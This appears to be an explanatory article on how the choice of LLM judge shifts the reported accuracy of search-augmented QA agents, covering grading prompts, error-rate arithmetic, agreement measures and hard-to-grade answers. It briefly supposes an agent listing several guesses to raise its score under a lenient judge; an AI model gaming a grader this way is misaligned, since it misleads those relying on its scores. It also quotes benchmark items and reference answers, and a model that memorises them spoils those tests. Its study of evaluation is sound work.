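# How the Choice of LLM Judge Changes the Reported Accuracy of Search-Augmented Question-Answering Agents

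## How does a language model grade a search agent's answer?

A search agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that searches the web before it answers a question. OpenAI and Google both offer one called Deep Research. The agent writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query, until it has an answer or reaches its step limit. Agents differ a lot in how many searches they make. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran several models on the same questions over a fixed collection of documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question, while the open-weight model Qwen3-32B made about one.

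Researchers compare agents by giving them the same questions and counting the right answers. A second language model, the judge, usually decides which answers are right. It grades each answer, usually as correct or incorrect, and the agent's reported accuracy is the share of questions whose answers the judge marked correct. This can differ from the true accuracy that readers want to know, which is the share that careful human graders would mark correct under the same rules. Reported accuracy depends on both the agent and the judge, because another judge can grade the same answers differently.

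### Hard questions with short answers

Most current tests of search agents are modeled on BrowseComp, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that OpenAI researchers released in 2025. Its 1,266 questions cover entertainment, science, history, politics, geography and other topics. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that human trainers wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. The BrowseComp researchers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research could not solve them.

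Each question comes with a reference answer, such as a name, title, date or number, that the benchmark's creators consider correct. They usually start with this answer and write a question that leads to it. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 questions in 13 languages. Its annotators started from a fact that anyone can verify online, then wrote a question that takes real searching to answer. They also listed acceptable aliases, and a second annotator checked that the answer was right and unique. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested uniqueness further by having several language models propose rival answers and people check whether any of them also fitted all the clues.

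The judge treats the reference answer as correct, so if the reference is wrong or incomplete, even a flawless judge returns a wrong verdict. While looking for supporting documents for BrowseComp questions, Chen and colleagues found one whose reference answer is based on a mix-up between two people with the same name. They dropped 13 more because the answer was ambiguous or not unique. One of these questions asks for the username of a story's author, but the reference gives only one of the three usernames credited with the story.

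### Why string matching gave way to judges

For years, researchers graded short answers with a few lines of code instead of a language model. Under the usual rule, exact match, the code lowercases the agent's answer and the reference answers, strips punctuation and articles, and accepts the agent's answer only if it then equals one of the references.

The rule worked tolerably while systems copied short phrases from a given text, but broke down when they began to write sentences. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference answer is "8 September 2010". The system replies in a full sentence that the game came out on "September 8, 2010", and string matching rejects it. Alternative names cause the same problem. One widely used question asks for Beijing's former name. The reference is "Peking", so string matching rejects "Jicheng", which is also a former name of the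 city.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human judgment. It used 301 questions from a popular benchmark and answers from 12 systems. Two people judged every distinct answer, and a third settled disagreements. When given only the question, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. A second version, which saw 64 worked examples first, ranked next to last by exact match and first by human judgment. Exact match was too strict for every system, but it was far stricter for those that wrote long answers, which is worse because it distorts the ranking. About half of the wrongly rejected answers expressed the reference answer in different words. Another 15% were more specific or less specific than the reference, as with "1960" and "July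 4, 1960".

Kamalloo and colleagues also tried an early form of the modern LLM judge. They showed InstructGPT the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. This cut the number of wrongly rejected answers from 493 to 149. But InstructGPT also accepted wrong answers, which exact match rarely does. It passed 30 of 47 wrong answers that contained unsupported detail, while GPT-4, given the same task, passed only 9. The researchers concluded at the time that nothing could replace human graders.

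Better models and more careful instructions helped researchers adopt model judges. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and used ChatGPT as the grader, with a long prompt full of worked examples. The grader labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, an answer that gives both names but adds that the model isn't sure counts as correct, while one that names Malia, Sasha and Susan counts as incorrect.

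The researchers read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with two of the grades, though they say they made no formal study of the grader's accuracy. In another check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and the grader rejected 56 of those answers. A reading by hand showed that 15 of the 56 were right. Those 15 are a small share of the 1,000 answers but more than a quarter of the rejections, and nobody looked for wrong answers among the 944 that the grader accepted.

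True accuracy can only be defined under a stated set of grading rules, and some apparent grading errors are disagreements about those rules. The SimpleQA prompt requires numbers to match to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so a reply of 8,333 UN volunteers fails if the reference is 8,282. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer, and the same reply now passes. This change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%.

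### The BrowseComp grading prompt, field by field

BrowseComp's grading prompt is shorter than SimpleQA's and has no worked examples. Chen and colleagues reprint the version they used. The prompt depends on the agent replying in a set format, with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

The judge's prompt contains the question, the agent's whole final response and the reference answer. It does not include the agent's searches, the pages the agent read, or any other agent's answer, so a lucky guess gets the same grade as a correct answer found through careful research. The judge then fills in four fields.

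The first is `extracted_final_answer`, where the judge copies the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if the response doesn't give one. This step handles answers written as full sentences, which made string matching fail. But even this step requires judgment when a response gives two candidate answers or when its explanation and its exact answer disagree.

In the second field, `reasoning`, the judge explains whether the extracted answer matches the reference, looking only at "meaningful differences". The judge must not comment on background, try to solve the problem, or argue for any answer other than the reference. BrowseComp questions are hard enough that most judges would get them wrong, so a judge that relied on its own answer would overrule correct answers from stronger agents. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as their judge, and as a search agent on the same questions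 GPT-4.1 reached 35.4% accuracy with the better of two search tools, against 70.1% for GPT-5. When GPT-4.1 is given the reference, it only has to compare two short phrases, which is much easier.

The third field, `correct`, holds the verdict. The judge writes "yes" if the extracted answer matches the reference or, for numbers, falls within a small margin of error. It writes "no" if there is "any inconsistency, ambiguity, non-equivalency". This is somewhat at odds with the previous line of the prompt, which refers to "meaningful differences" and so suggests that the judge can ignore small ones. The prompt also doesn't define "small margin". Two judges can therefore both follow the instructions and give different verdicts on the same answer.

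The judge copies the agent's stated confidence into the last field, `confidence`, which does not affect the verdict. Researchers use this field to check whether agents' confidence matches their accuracy.

Benchmarks that follow BrowseComp do not always keep all of these rules. Aji and colleagues use a prompt with the same four fields and tell the judge to rely only on the reference answer. They leave out the explicit ban on solving the question, the margin for numbers and the instruction to fail ambiguous answers. They ask the judge to answer "yes or no" and to focus on meaningful differences.

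### One question, three answers

In easy cases, the judge does little of the work, as an example question from Aji and colleagues shows. The question, written in German, starts from a YouTube video about update 1.58 of ETS2, a truck-driving game. The YouTuber drives through a town and remarks that the developers put a 30 speed-limit sign on the right post but got the surface of the sidewalk wrong. At the real location, a bank stands a few metres back on the left. The agent has to identify which of the bank's continuing operations had the second-highest operating profit, according to its remuneration report for 2010. The reference answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank".

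Suppose an agent replies that the division was "Wealth Management and Swiss Bank". Exact match would reject this, if only because of the "and". A judge extracts the name, finds no meaningful difference from the reference answer, and outputs "yes".

If another agent replies "Investment Bank", the judge extracts that answer and writes "no" because the correct answer is a different division. The agent gets no credit, even if it found the video, the street, the bank and the report and only misread one row of a table.

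Now suppose the reply is "Wealth Management". A lenient judge could accept it as a short form of the right division's name, but a strict one could reject it as ambiguous, because half the name is missing and a bank may well have more than one wealth-management division. Resolving the ambiguity would require knowledge of the bank's structure in 2010, which is close to the research the judge should not be doing. The wording that Chen and colleagues used includes a clause about ambiguity that favours "no". Aji and colleagues' wording has no such clause, but their judge receives every accepted form of the reference answer, so an annotator who had listed the short form as an alias would have settled the matter in advance. Judges also disagree on other kinds of answers.

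### From verdicts to an accuracy

The arithmetic is simple:

reported accuracy = answers marked correct ÷ all questions

In *HyperBrowseComp*, the best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash with Google's own search, got 134 "yes" verdicts on 423 questions (31.68%). If one of those answers had been "Wealth Management" and a stricter judge had failed it, the score would have been 133 out of 423 (31.44%), or 0.24 percentage points lower.

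Each verdict affects the score more on the smaller samples that researchers often use to save money. *AgentFugue* (2026) reports BrowseComp results on 200 questions, so each verdict changes the score by half a percentage point. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 60 validation questions, so each verdict changes the score by 1.7 points.

The formula's result depends on what counts as wrong. Aji and colleagues count an answer as incorrect if the judge's output contains no readable "yes" or "no", so a judge that garbles its format lowers the agent's score. They also count crashed runs as incorrect. Gemini 3.7 Flash in the multi-agent system OWL crashed on 93 questions and got 75 right, which is 17.7% of all questions but 22.7% of those it finished.

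BrowseComp grades each answer as either correct or incorrect, so declining to answer also counts as wrong. SimpleQA has a third grade for questions the model did not attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all SimpleQA questions correctly, but 44.5% of those it attempted.

### Who judges whom

Judges fall into three types, based on their relation to the models they grade. In self-judging, the model that wrote the answer also judges it, in a fresh context that doesn't include the search history. A same-family judge is another model from the same developer and model line. An outside judge comes from a different family than any of the systems being compared.

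Aji and colleagues used self-judging for their headline results. Each model's grading call contained only the question, the model's complete response and the accepted reference answers. They argue that short, unambiguous references leave little room for favouritism, and they tested this by having other judges regrade the same saved answers. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.8 points, but an average can hide larger changes. Self-judging also gives each model family in the table a different grader, so if Gemini scores higher than GPT, part of the gap could come from Gemini grading more leniently.

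The three judges in that swap have different relationships to the models under test, which all came from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT lines. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from two Chinese developers, are outside judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash grades its own answers, those of Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same line, and those of the competing GPT models.

Using the same judge for every system does not make that judge independent of the systems it grades. In the main results of Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 grades its own answers, those of other OpenAI models such as GPT-5, and those of competing Claude and Gemini models. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, also chose GPT-4.1 to grade a set of models that includes GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 graded OpenAI models' answers more leniently, the Claude and Gemini models would look worse by comparison, even if every verdict on their own answers was correct.

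### Grading against a reference and preference judging

Much of the research on biased judges concerns a different task, preference judging, in which the judge sees a question and two responses and picks the better one, usually without a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential early study, used this format for open-ended conversation, where many replies can be good.

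*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats, including scoring a single response on a scale, such as 1 to 10, and grading with a reference answer. The guide recommends using a reference answer for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. One prompt in a 2023 study combines the two formats by giving the judge a reference answer and requesting a rating from 1 to 10.

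Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, write the reference format as a function. The judge *J* takes the question *x*, the answer *a* and the reference *r*, and returns a verdict *V*:

*V* = *J*(*x*, *a*, *r*)

A preference judge computes something like *J*(*x*, *a*, *b*), where *b* is a second answer instead of a reference. Without a reference, nothing outside the judge determines what is right, so a bias toward long replies or its own phrasing can decide the outcome directly. With a reference, "Investment Bank" should fail however well the agent writes. Bias then mainly affects answers like "Wealth Management", where it is unclear whether the answer matches the reference, and answers where the judge ignores its instructions and grades against its own answer instead of the reference. A bias measured on preference judgments may therefore be much smaller on BrowseComp-style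 questions. How much smaller depends on how many answers are doubtful and which systems tend to produce them.

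## How do a judge's mistakes turn into a wrong accuracy?

A judge can reject a right answer, which lowers the agent's score, or accept a wrong one, which raises it. The gap between the score and the true accuracy depends on how often the judge makes each mistake and on how many of the agent's answers are right.

### The accuracy formula

Let *p* be the agent's true accuracy. Let *s* be the judge's true-acceptance rate (the share of right answers it marks correct) and *f* its false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it marks correct). Right answers then add *p*·*s* to the reported accuracy *A*, and wrong answers add (1 − *p*)·*f*:

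*A* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

If 300 of 1,000 answers are right, a judge with *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01 accepts 297 of the right answers and 7 of the 700 wrong ones. It therefore reports an accuracy of 30.4% instead of 30%.

The same formula can be rearranged:

*A* = *f* + *J*·*p*, where *J* = *s* − *f*

Reported accuracy rises in a straight line with true accuracy. An agent with no right answers still scores *f*, a perfect agent scores only *s*, and each extra point of true accuracy adds *J* points to the reported accuracy. Statisticians call this slope Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, in which case the reported accuracy doesn't depend on the agent's true accuracy.

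Accepting wrong answers raises the score and rejecting right ones lowers it, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that they cancel when the true accuracy *p* equals *f* ÷ (*f* + 1 − *s*). The judge overstates accuracy when *p* is below that value and understates it when *p* is above. In the paper's example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so the mistakes cancel at a true accuracy of 75%. Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can also correct the score by calculating *p* from it, though in practice both rates have to be estimated from a sample of human-graded answers.

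Real judges can make mostly one kind of mistake. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 verdicts per judge on grade-school math problems, where the judges saw the reference answer. Google's Gemma-2-27b had a false-acceptance rate of 15% and rejected no right answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10% of the right ones. Every error involved units. At those rates, an agent with a true accuracy of 50% would score 57.5% with Gemma as the judge and 45% with GPT-4o. Gemma did much better on factual questions from the HotPotQA benchmark, with 4% false acceptances and 1% false rejections. These samples are small, so a rate of 1% means a single answer.

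So *s* and *f* depend on what the judge has to grade, and a few awkward items can produce many of the errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge checked whether responses contained the elements on a checklist. It marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present and 0.1% of the present ones as absent, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. The formula is exact for the answers on which *s* and *f* were measured, but using the same rates for another benchmark or agent assumes that they don't change.

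### What happens when the judge changes

In a judge swap the answers stay the same, so *p* stays the same and only the error rates change:

*A*₂ − *A*₁ = *p*·(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (1 − *p*)·(*f*₂ − *f*₁)

The judge above (*s* = 0.99, *f* = 0.01) is about equally prone to both mistakes. A strict judge (*s* = 0.92, *f* = 0.005) accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones.

| True accuracy | Balanced judge reports | Strict judge reports | Difference |
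|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.4% | 27.95% | 2.45 points |
| 60% | 59.8% | 55.4% | 4.4 points |
| 90% | 89.2% | 82.85% | 6.35 points |

The strict judge lowers an agent's reported accuracy by more as the agent improves, because its main fault is rejecting right answers and a better agent gives more of them. The choice of judge can therefore matter a good deal once agents get good at a benchmark, even if it barely mattered when the benchmark was new. A lenient judge's extra false acceptances raise reported accuracy most on a hard benchmark, where agents give many wrong answers.

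Measuring the shift doesn't require knowing *p*, *s* or *f*. It is enough to count the flips, meaning the answers on which the two judges give different verdicts. An upward flip goes from incorrect to correct and a downward flip goes the other way. On *N* questions:

*A*₂ − *A*₁ = (upward flips − downward flips) ÷ *N*

With 2,000 questions and a true accuracy of 30%, the balanced judge accepts 608 answers and the strict judge 559, a net loss of 49 accepted answers, or 2.45 points, as in the table. The same net loss could come from 49 verdicts changing from accept to reject and none changing the other way, or from 149 changing to reject and 100 to accept. The shift of at most 0.8 points that Aji and colleagues found when they swapped judges is also a net figure, so it sets no upper limit on how many individual verdicts changed.

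Judges that make about the same number of errors can therefore change a score by different amounts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had judges mark answers as accurate or not. At default settings, GLM-5.3 made 59 errors and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 63, so the judges were almost equally accurate, at 96.7% and 96.5%. But 86% of GLM-5.3's errors were lenient, compared with 54% of Haiku's. That works out to 51 wrong acceptances and 8 wrong rejections for GLM-5.3, and 34 and 29 for Haiku. On roughly 1,800 verdicts, GLM-5.3 would overstate the accuracy of the answers by about 2.4 percentage points and Haiku by about 0.3.

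### What happens to the gap between two systems

Many readers care less about the exact score than about which system is better. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, *f* drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

*A*₁ − *A*₂ = *J*·(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The reported gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by *J*, so their order stays the same as long as *J* is above zero. A true gap of 10 points becomes 9.8 under the balanced judge, which has a *J* of 0.98, and 9.15 under the strict judge.

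This is why *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) recommends using *J* to choose a judge when the aim is to compare models. The judge with the higher *J* can still be worse at estimating a single score. In one of the paper's cases, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses, for a *J* of 0.61. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%, for a *J* of 0.49. The paper's counts give a reported violation rate of 19.6% for the first judge and 11.6% for the second, which is much closer to the true 8.3%. But if two models truly differed by 10 points, the first judge would show a gap of 6.1 points and the second only 4.9.

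All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rates for each system. If it doesn't, the systems' ranking can reverse. Suppose system X has a true accuracy of 50% and system Y 49%. The judge accepts 99% of right answers from both, but it accepts 1% of X's wrong answers and 4% of Y's. X then scores 50.0% and Y scores 50.55%.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general condition. In the notation used here:

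*A*ʏ − *A*x = *J*x·(*p*ʏ − *p*x) + *p*ʏ·(*s*ʏ − *s*x) + (1 − *p*ʏ)·(*f*ʏ − *f*x)

The first term is the true gap after shrinking. The other two add up to the extra credit Y gets because the judge's error rates differ between the two agents. The order reverses when this extra credit has the opposite sign to the shrunken gap and is larger in size. In the example, the true gap contributes −0.98 points and the extra credit +1.53, which leaves Y ahead by 0.55. Small true gaps are easier to reverse. A difference of about 2 points in false-acceptance rates is enough to reverse this one-point gap, but if Y's true accuracy were 40%, it would take more than 16 points.

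Judges' mistakes can reverse the order of two models in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where one model's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than another's, but two judges each scored it about 12 points lower. Those judges were very poor at the task, however, with a *J* below 0.2 on one of the two models.

A judge's error rate could differ between systems, for example because one system's wrong answers are closer to correct or because it hedges more. Li's judges accepted failed code patches from stronger agents more often than those from weaker agents on the same task. On its own, this would exaggerate the stronger agent's lead. The judges saw the problem and the patch but no reference solution, so the effect may well be smaller when a judge checks short answers against a reference.

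The rates can also differ when the judge treats every system alike, because the systems answer different questions correctly. Suppose X alone solves 60 questions out of 1,000 and Y alone solves 50, which puts X ahead by one point. If X's 60 are hard to grade, with a *J* of 0.75, and Y's 50 are easy, with a *J* of 0.95, then X gains 45 verdicts on average and Y gains 47.5, which puts Y ahead by a quarter of a point in the reported accuracy.

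### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders or another judge. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. This rate limits how far two scores can differ. If two graders agree on 97% of a set of answers, the accuracies they report for that set can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

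*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. In the study, 11 language models and two string-matching rules graded short trivia answers against references. The paper reports that judges with over 90% agreement with humans could still give scores more than 10 points off, which is arithmetically impossible on one system's answers. Presumably the agreement rate is an average over the nine systems tested, and the large error belongs to one of them. A judge with a good average agreement rate can therefore still give a particular system a score that is far off.

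A judge can also easily reach a high agreement rate when most answers are plainly wrong. If an agent gets 5% of the questions right, a judge that always writes "incorrect" agrees with careful humans 95% of the time. At the same true accuracy, the strict judge from the table agrees with the truth on 99.1% of answers, slightly more than the balanced judge's 99.0%. At a true accuracy of 90%, the strict judge's agreement drops to 92.75%, while the balanced judge's stays at 99%. Researchers who validated both judges on a weak agent could easily pick the wrong one for a strong agent.

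Cohen's kappa tries to remove the agreement that would arise by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define it as:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two judges judged independently, each accepting answers at its usual rate. Suppose two judges each mark 10% of answers correct and agree on 92%. By chance, both would mark the same answer correct 1% of the time and incorrect 81% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. If each judge had marked half the answers correct, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

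Norman and colleagues measured 21 judges on preference judgments. On one benchmark, agreement rates were 33 to 41 points above kappa. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Part of the gap between agreement and kappa may come from ties, which their agreement rate leaves out.

Kappa has its own problems. It also depends on how many answers are right, as Collot and colleagues point out. The balanced judge, compared with the truth, has a kappa of 0.98 when half the answers are right and 0.66 when 1% are, although its error rates are the same in both cases. And kappa doesn't show whether disagreements cancel. Consider two pairs of judges, each with 90% agreement:

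- One judge marks 30% of answers correct and the other marks 20%, all of them among the first judge's 30%. Kappa is 0.74 and the reported accuracies differ by 10 points.
- Both judges mark 25% correct, and each accepts 5% that the other rejects. Kappa is 0.73 and the reported accuracies are identical.

Thakur and colleagues prefer a related measure, Scott's pi, because kappa's chance term uses each judge's own acceptance rate, which partly cancels out a difference in leniency. Switching to pi changes almost nothing in these two cases. It is 0.73 in both, so the upward and downward flips still have to be reported separately.

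Agreement between judges also does not show that either is right. If two judges wrongly accept the same 40 answers out of 1,000 and make no other mistakes, their agreement is 100%, their kappa is 1, and both scores are 4 points too high. Thakur and colleagues found a shared weakness like this in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, which come from different developers. The study's rules counted an underspecified answer, such as "December" for "December 20", as incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of such answers and Llama-3 70B only 23%, though both rejected more than 96% of answers that named the wrong thing.

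Judges may also have learned the same facts about the world. They could then all overrule the same reference answer, and their agreement would seem to confirm the grade. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and had judges grade the same answers again. When the replacements were random, the grading accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 97.6% to 64.2% on one question set and from 96.0% to 36.2% on another. In a study of preference judging, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that majority votes did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent, even when the judges were different models.

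### Judge error, sampling error and rerun noise

Even with a perfect judge, a score has sampling error, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. The best score in *HyperBrowseComp*, 31.68% on 423 questions, has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. Ten times as many questions would cut that margin to 1.4 points but would not reduce the error caused by the judge. Even on a million questions, the strict judge would give an agent with a true accuracy of 30% a score of 27.95%.

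*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates sampling error from prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Swapping the judge changes neither the questions nor the saved answers, so neither source of noise can explain the change in score. A margin of 4.4 points is no reason to dismiss a shift of 2 points, because the margin describes how the score might change with new questions, and both judges graded the same ones.

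Because of sampling error, the two judges might not differ in the same direction on other, similar questions. Li, like Yang and colleagues, checks for this with McNemar's test for paired verdicts, which counts only the flips. If neither judge were more lenient, upward and downward flips should be about equally common, and a split as uneven as eight downward flips and no upward ones, in either direction, would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Twelve downward and four upward flips give the same net change of eight, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time. Li also runs the test separately on tasks that both agents failed, to see whether the judge's false-acceptance rate differs between agents, and on tasks that both solved, to see whether its true-acceptance rate does.

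Rerun noise is a separate problem, in which the same judge changes its verdict on the same answer. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each with a fixed model version and temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The task was mostly preference judging. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the least stable judge changed up to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5%, yet every model's overall win or loss against the baseline stayed the same across the ten runs.

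Most of the random variation between reruns averages out in the total score. If 50 of 1,000 verdicts are equally likely to go either way, the score typically lands about 0.35 points from its average. But *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), also on preference judging, found that an unchanged rerun altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts and moved the total by about a point, enough to matter when comparing systems with close scores. The paper recommends comparing any change in the grading setup with an unchanged repeat. Testing a change of judge therefore means running each judge at least twice, because some of the verdicts that differ between two judges would also have changed if either judge had been rerun.

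Averaging many runs removes the noise but not the bias. If a judge accepts a wrong answer in half of its runs, that answer earns an average of half a point when it deserves none, and this is part of *f*. A judge can also be very consistent and still biased, because the same bias can recur in every run. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with themselves across reruns, while showing a strong bias toward responses in a particular position.

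## On which answers do judges disagree?

Judges agree on most answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects, and ten other models graded its answers against the reference answers. Each judge used three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 setups. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 answers, and at least 90% of the setups agreed on another 124. The remaining 47 answers, about 8%, account for 1,004 of the judges' 1,267 errors. If two judges report different accuracies for the same system, the difference probably comes from a small number of hard-to-grade answers.

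When building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models and had SimpleQA's original grader mark each one ten times at a high temperature. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. This method finds answers that one judge grades inconsistently, but two judges are likely to disagree on many of the same answers.

### Numbers that are nearly right

One SimpleQA question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200. A model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, and the grader's verdict varied from run to run. SimpleQA's rule about the last significant figure doesn't help much, because 180 rounds to 200 and passes if only the 2 in "200" is significant, but fails if all three digits are.

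The same rule was very strict for large numbers. The reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578. The grader marked a model's answer of 2,111,532 incorrect, although it was off by only 46.

To set the acceptable ranges that replaced this rule, Haas and colleagues sorted 201 numeric questions by the kind of quantity involved:

- 89 still need an exact match, because the answer is a count of 50 or less or is exact by nature.
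- 84 have medium-sized answers, roughly 51 to 10,000, and allow a margin of about 1%.
- 12 have larger answers and allow about 5%.
- 16 get no range, because the answer is really a code or identifier, or is an obvious data error.

With a 1% margin around 200, the answer of 180 stars fails. The range for Edinburgh Castle is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so the answer that was off by 46 now passes.

The ranges take the decision away from the judge, so different judges should agree more often. But someone still has to choose the margin, and the choice can look odd. The castle question asks for the "exact number" of visitors, yet an answer that is off by 100,000 would now pass.

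Vague numbers need a separate rule. Suppose the reference is 120,000 with a range of 118,000 to 122,000. Under the new prompt, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, on the grounds that they neither confirm nor contradict the reference. Whether "around 100k" contradicts the reference is debatable, and a judge with a shorter prompt could easily mark it incorrect.

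### Other names and other levels of detail

When the answer is a name, the judge has to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Sometimes the response states that they do. For example, the SimpleQA Verified prompt includes a response that gives the Obama daughters' names as Malia Ann and Natasha Marian, then adds that people usually call them Malia and Sasha, so any judge can match it to the reference.

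Translated names are harder to judge. Suppose the reference answer is the film title "Spirited Away", and an agent that has been reading Japanese pages replies "Sen to Chihiro no Kamikakushi". This is the film's Japanese title, but it shares no words with the English one, so a judge can match them only if it has already learned the Japanese title. BrowseComp's grading prompt forbids the judge to solve the question itself, but comparing names requires some outside knowledge. Some judges have learned more aliases than others, so two judges following the same instructions can disagree on this answer. The alias lists that Aji and colleagues give their judge reduce the problem, but only for names that an annotator thought of.

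Answers can also be less specific than the reference. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, judges often accepted "December" when the reference was "December 20". Whether accepting such an answer is a mistake depends on the question, and the SimpleQA Verified prompt instructs the judge to check what the question asked for. One of its examples asks in which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters legally marry, and either the episode number or the title is enough to match the reference, "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding". "San Francisco" is also enough when the question asks for a city and the reference is "San Francisco, California".

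Sometimes the reference has the wrong level of detail. Haas and colleagues found questions that ask for a month and year but have a full date as the reference, and others with the opposite problem. They corrected these from the sources. Without the correction, a judge that only compares the reply with the reference could reject a reply that gives exactly what the question asked for.

Some developers try to settle differences in wording before the judge sees the answer. The published code of FoldAgent, a search agent, first normalises answers by removing differences in parenthetical remarks, years, small words, word order, titles before names and some first names. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that this can let a partial answer count as correct. For example, a program that deletes years and brackets turns both "Hamlet (1996)" and "Hamlet (2000)" into "Hamlet", so even a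 perfect judge couldn't tell the two films apart.

For their own search agent, Li and colleagues use normalisation only to flag answers that might be equivalent to the reference. Their program accepts an answer outright only if it exactly matches the reference or a listed alias, or is the same number written plainly. Other fixed rules count against an answer if its numbers conflict with the reference or it adds a qualifier to a title. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judges every answer the program hasn't accepted. If its verdict conflicts with the rules, or the answer looks suspiciously close to the reference, the model gives three more verdicts, which count only if all three agree. If they don't, the researchers treat the answer as ambiguous and exclude that run from the agent's training.

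This stricter check accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects some right ones. Li and colleagues don't report how many of each, so we can't easily tell whether the resulting score is closer to the true accuracy or just lower.

### Hedges, extra claims and incomplete lists

A lenient judge might accept a response that lists several guesses if one of them is correct. For example, a response might say that Obama's daughters are Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, without settling on one. If judges generally accepted such responses, an agent could raise its score by listing guesses.

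Under the new SimpleQA Verified prompt, the judge grades the one answer that a response finally commits to. A response that never commits to an answer counts as not attempted.

BrowseComp's judge has no such category. The judge must first copy one final answer from the agent's response, but its prompt already contains the reference answer, so it could pick the matching candidate from a list even if the agent never chose it.

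A response can also give the right answer and then add something doubtful. One question asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950, which conflicts with the question's dates. The original grader scored this response inconsistently. Haas and colleagues now tell the judge to grade only the part that directly answers the question and to ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference, so this response passes. An answer that names Malia, Sasha and Susan still fails, because the false claim is part of the answer itself.

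That rule works badly if the reference list is too short. In the BrowseComp question about a story's author, the reference gives only one of three credited usernames. An agent that finds all three might be marked wrong for the same reason as the answer containing "Susan", even though its answer is better than the reference.

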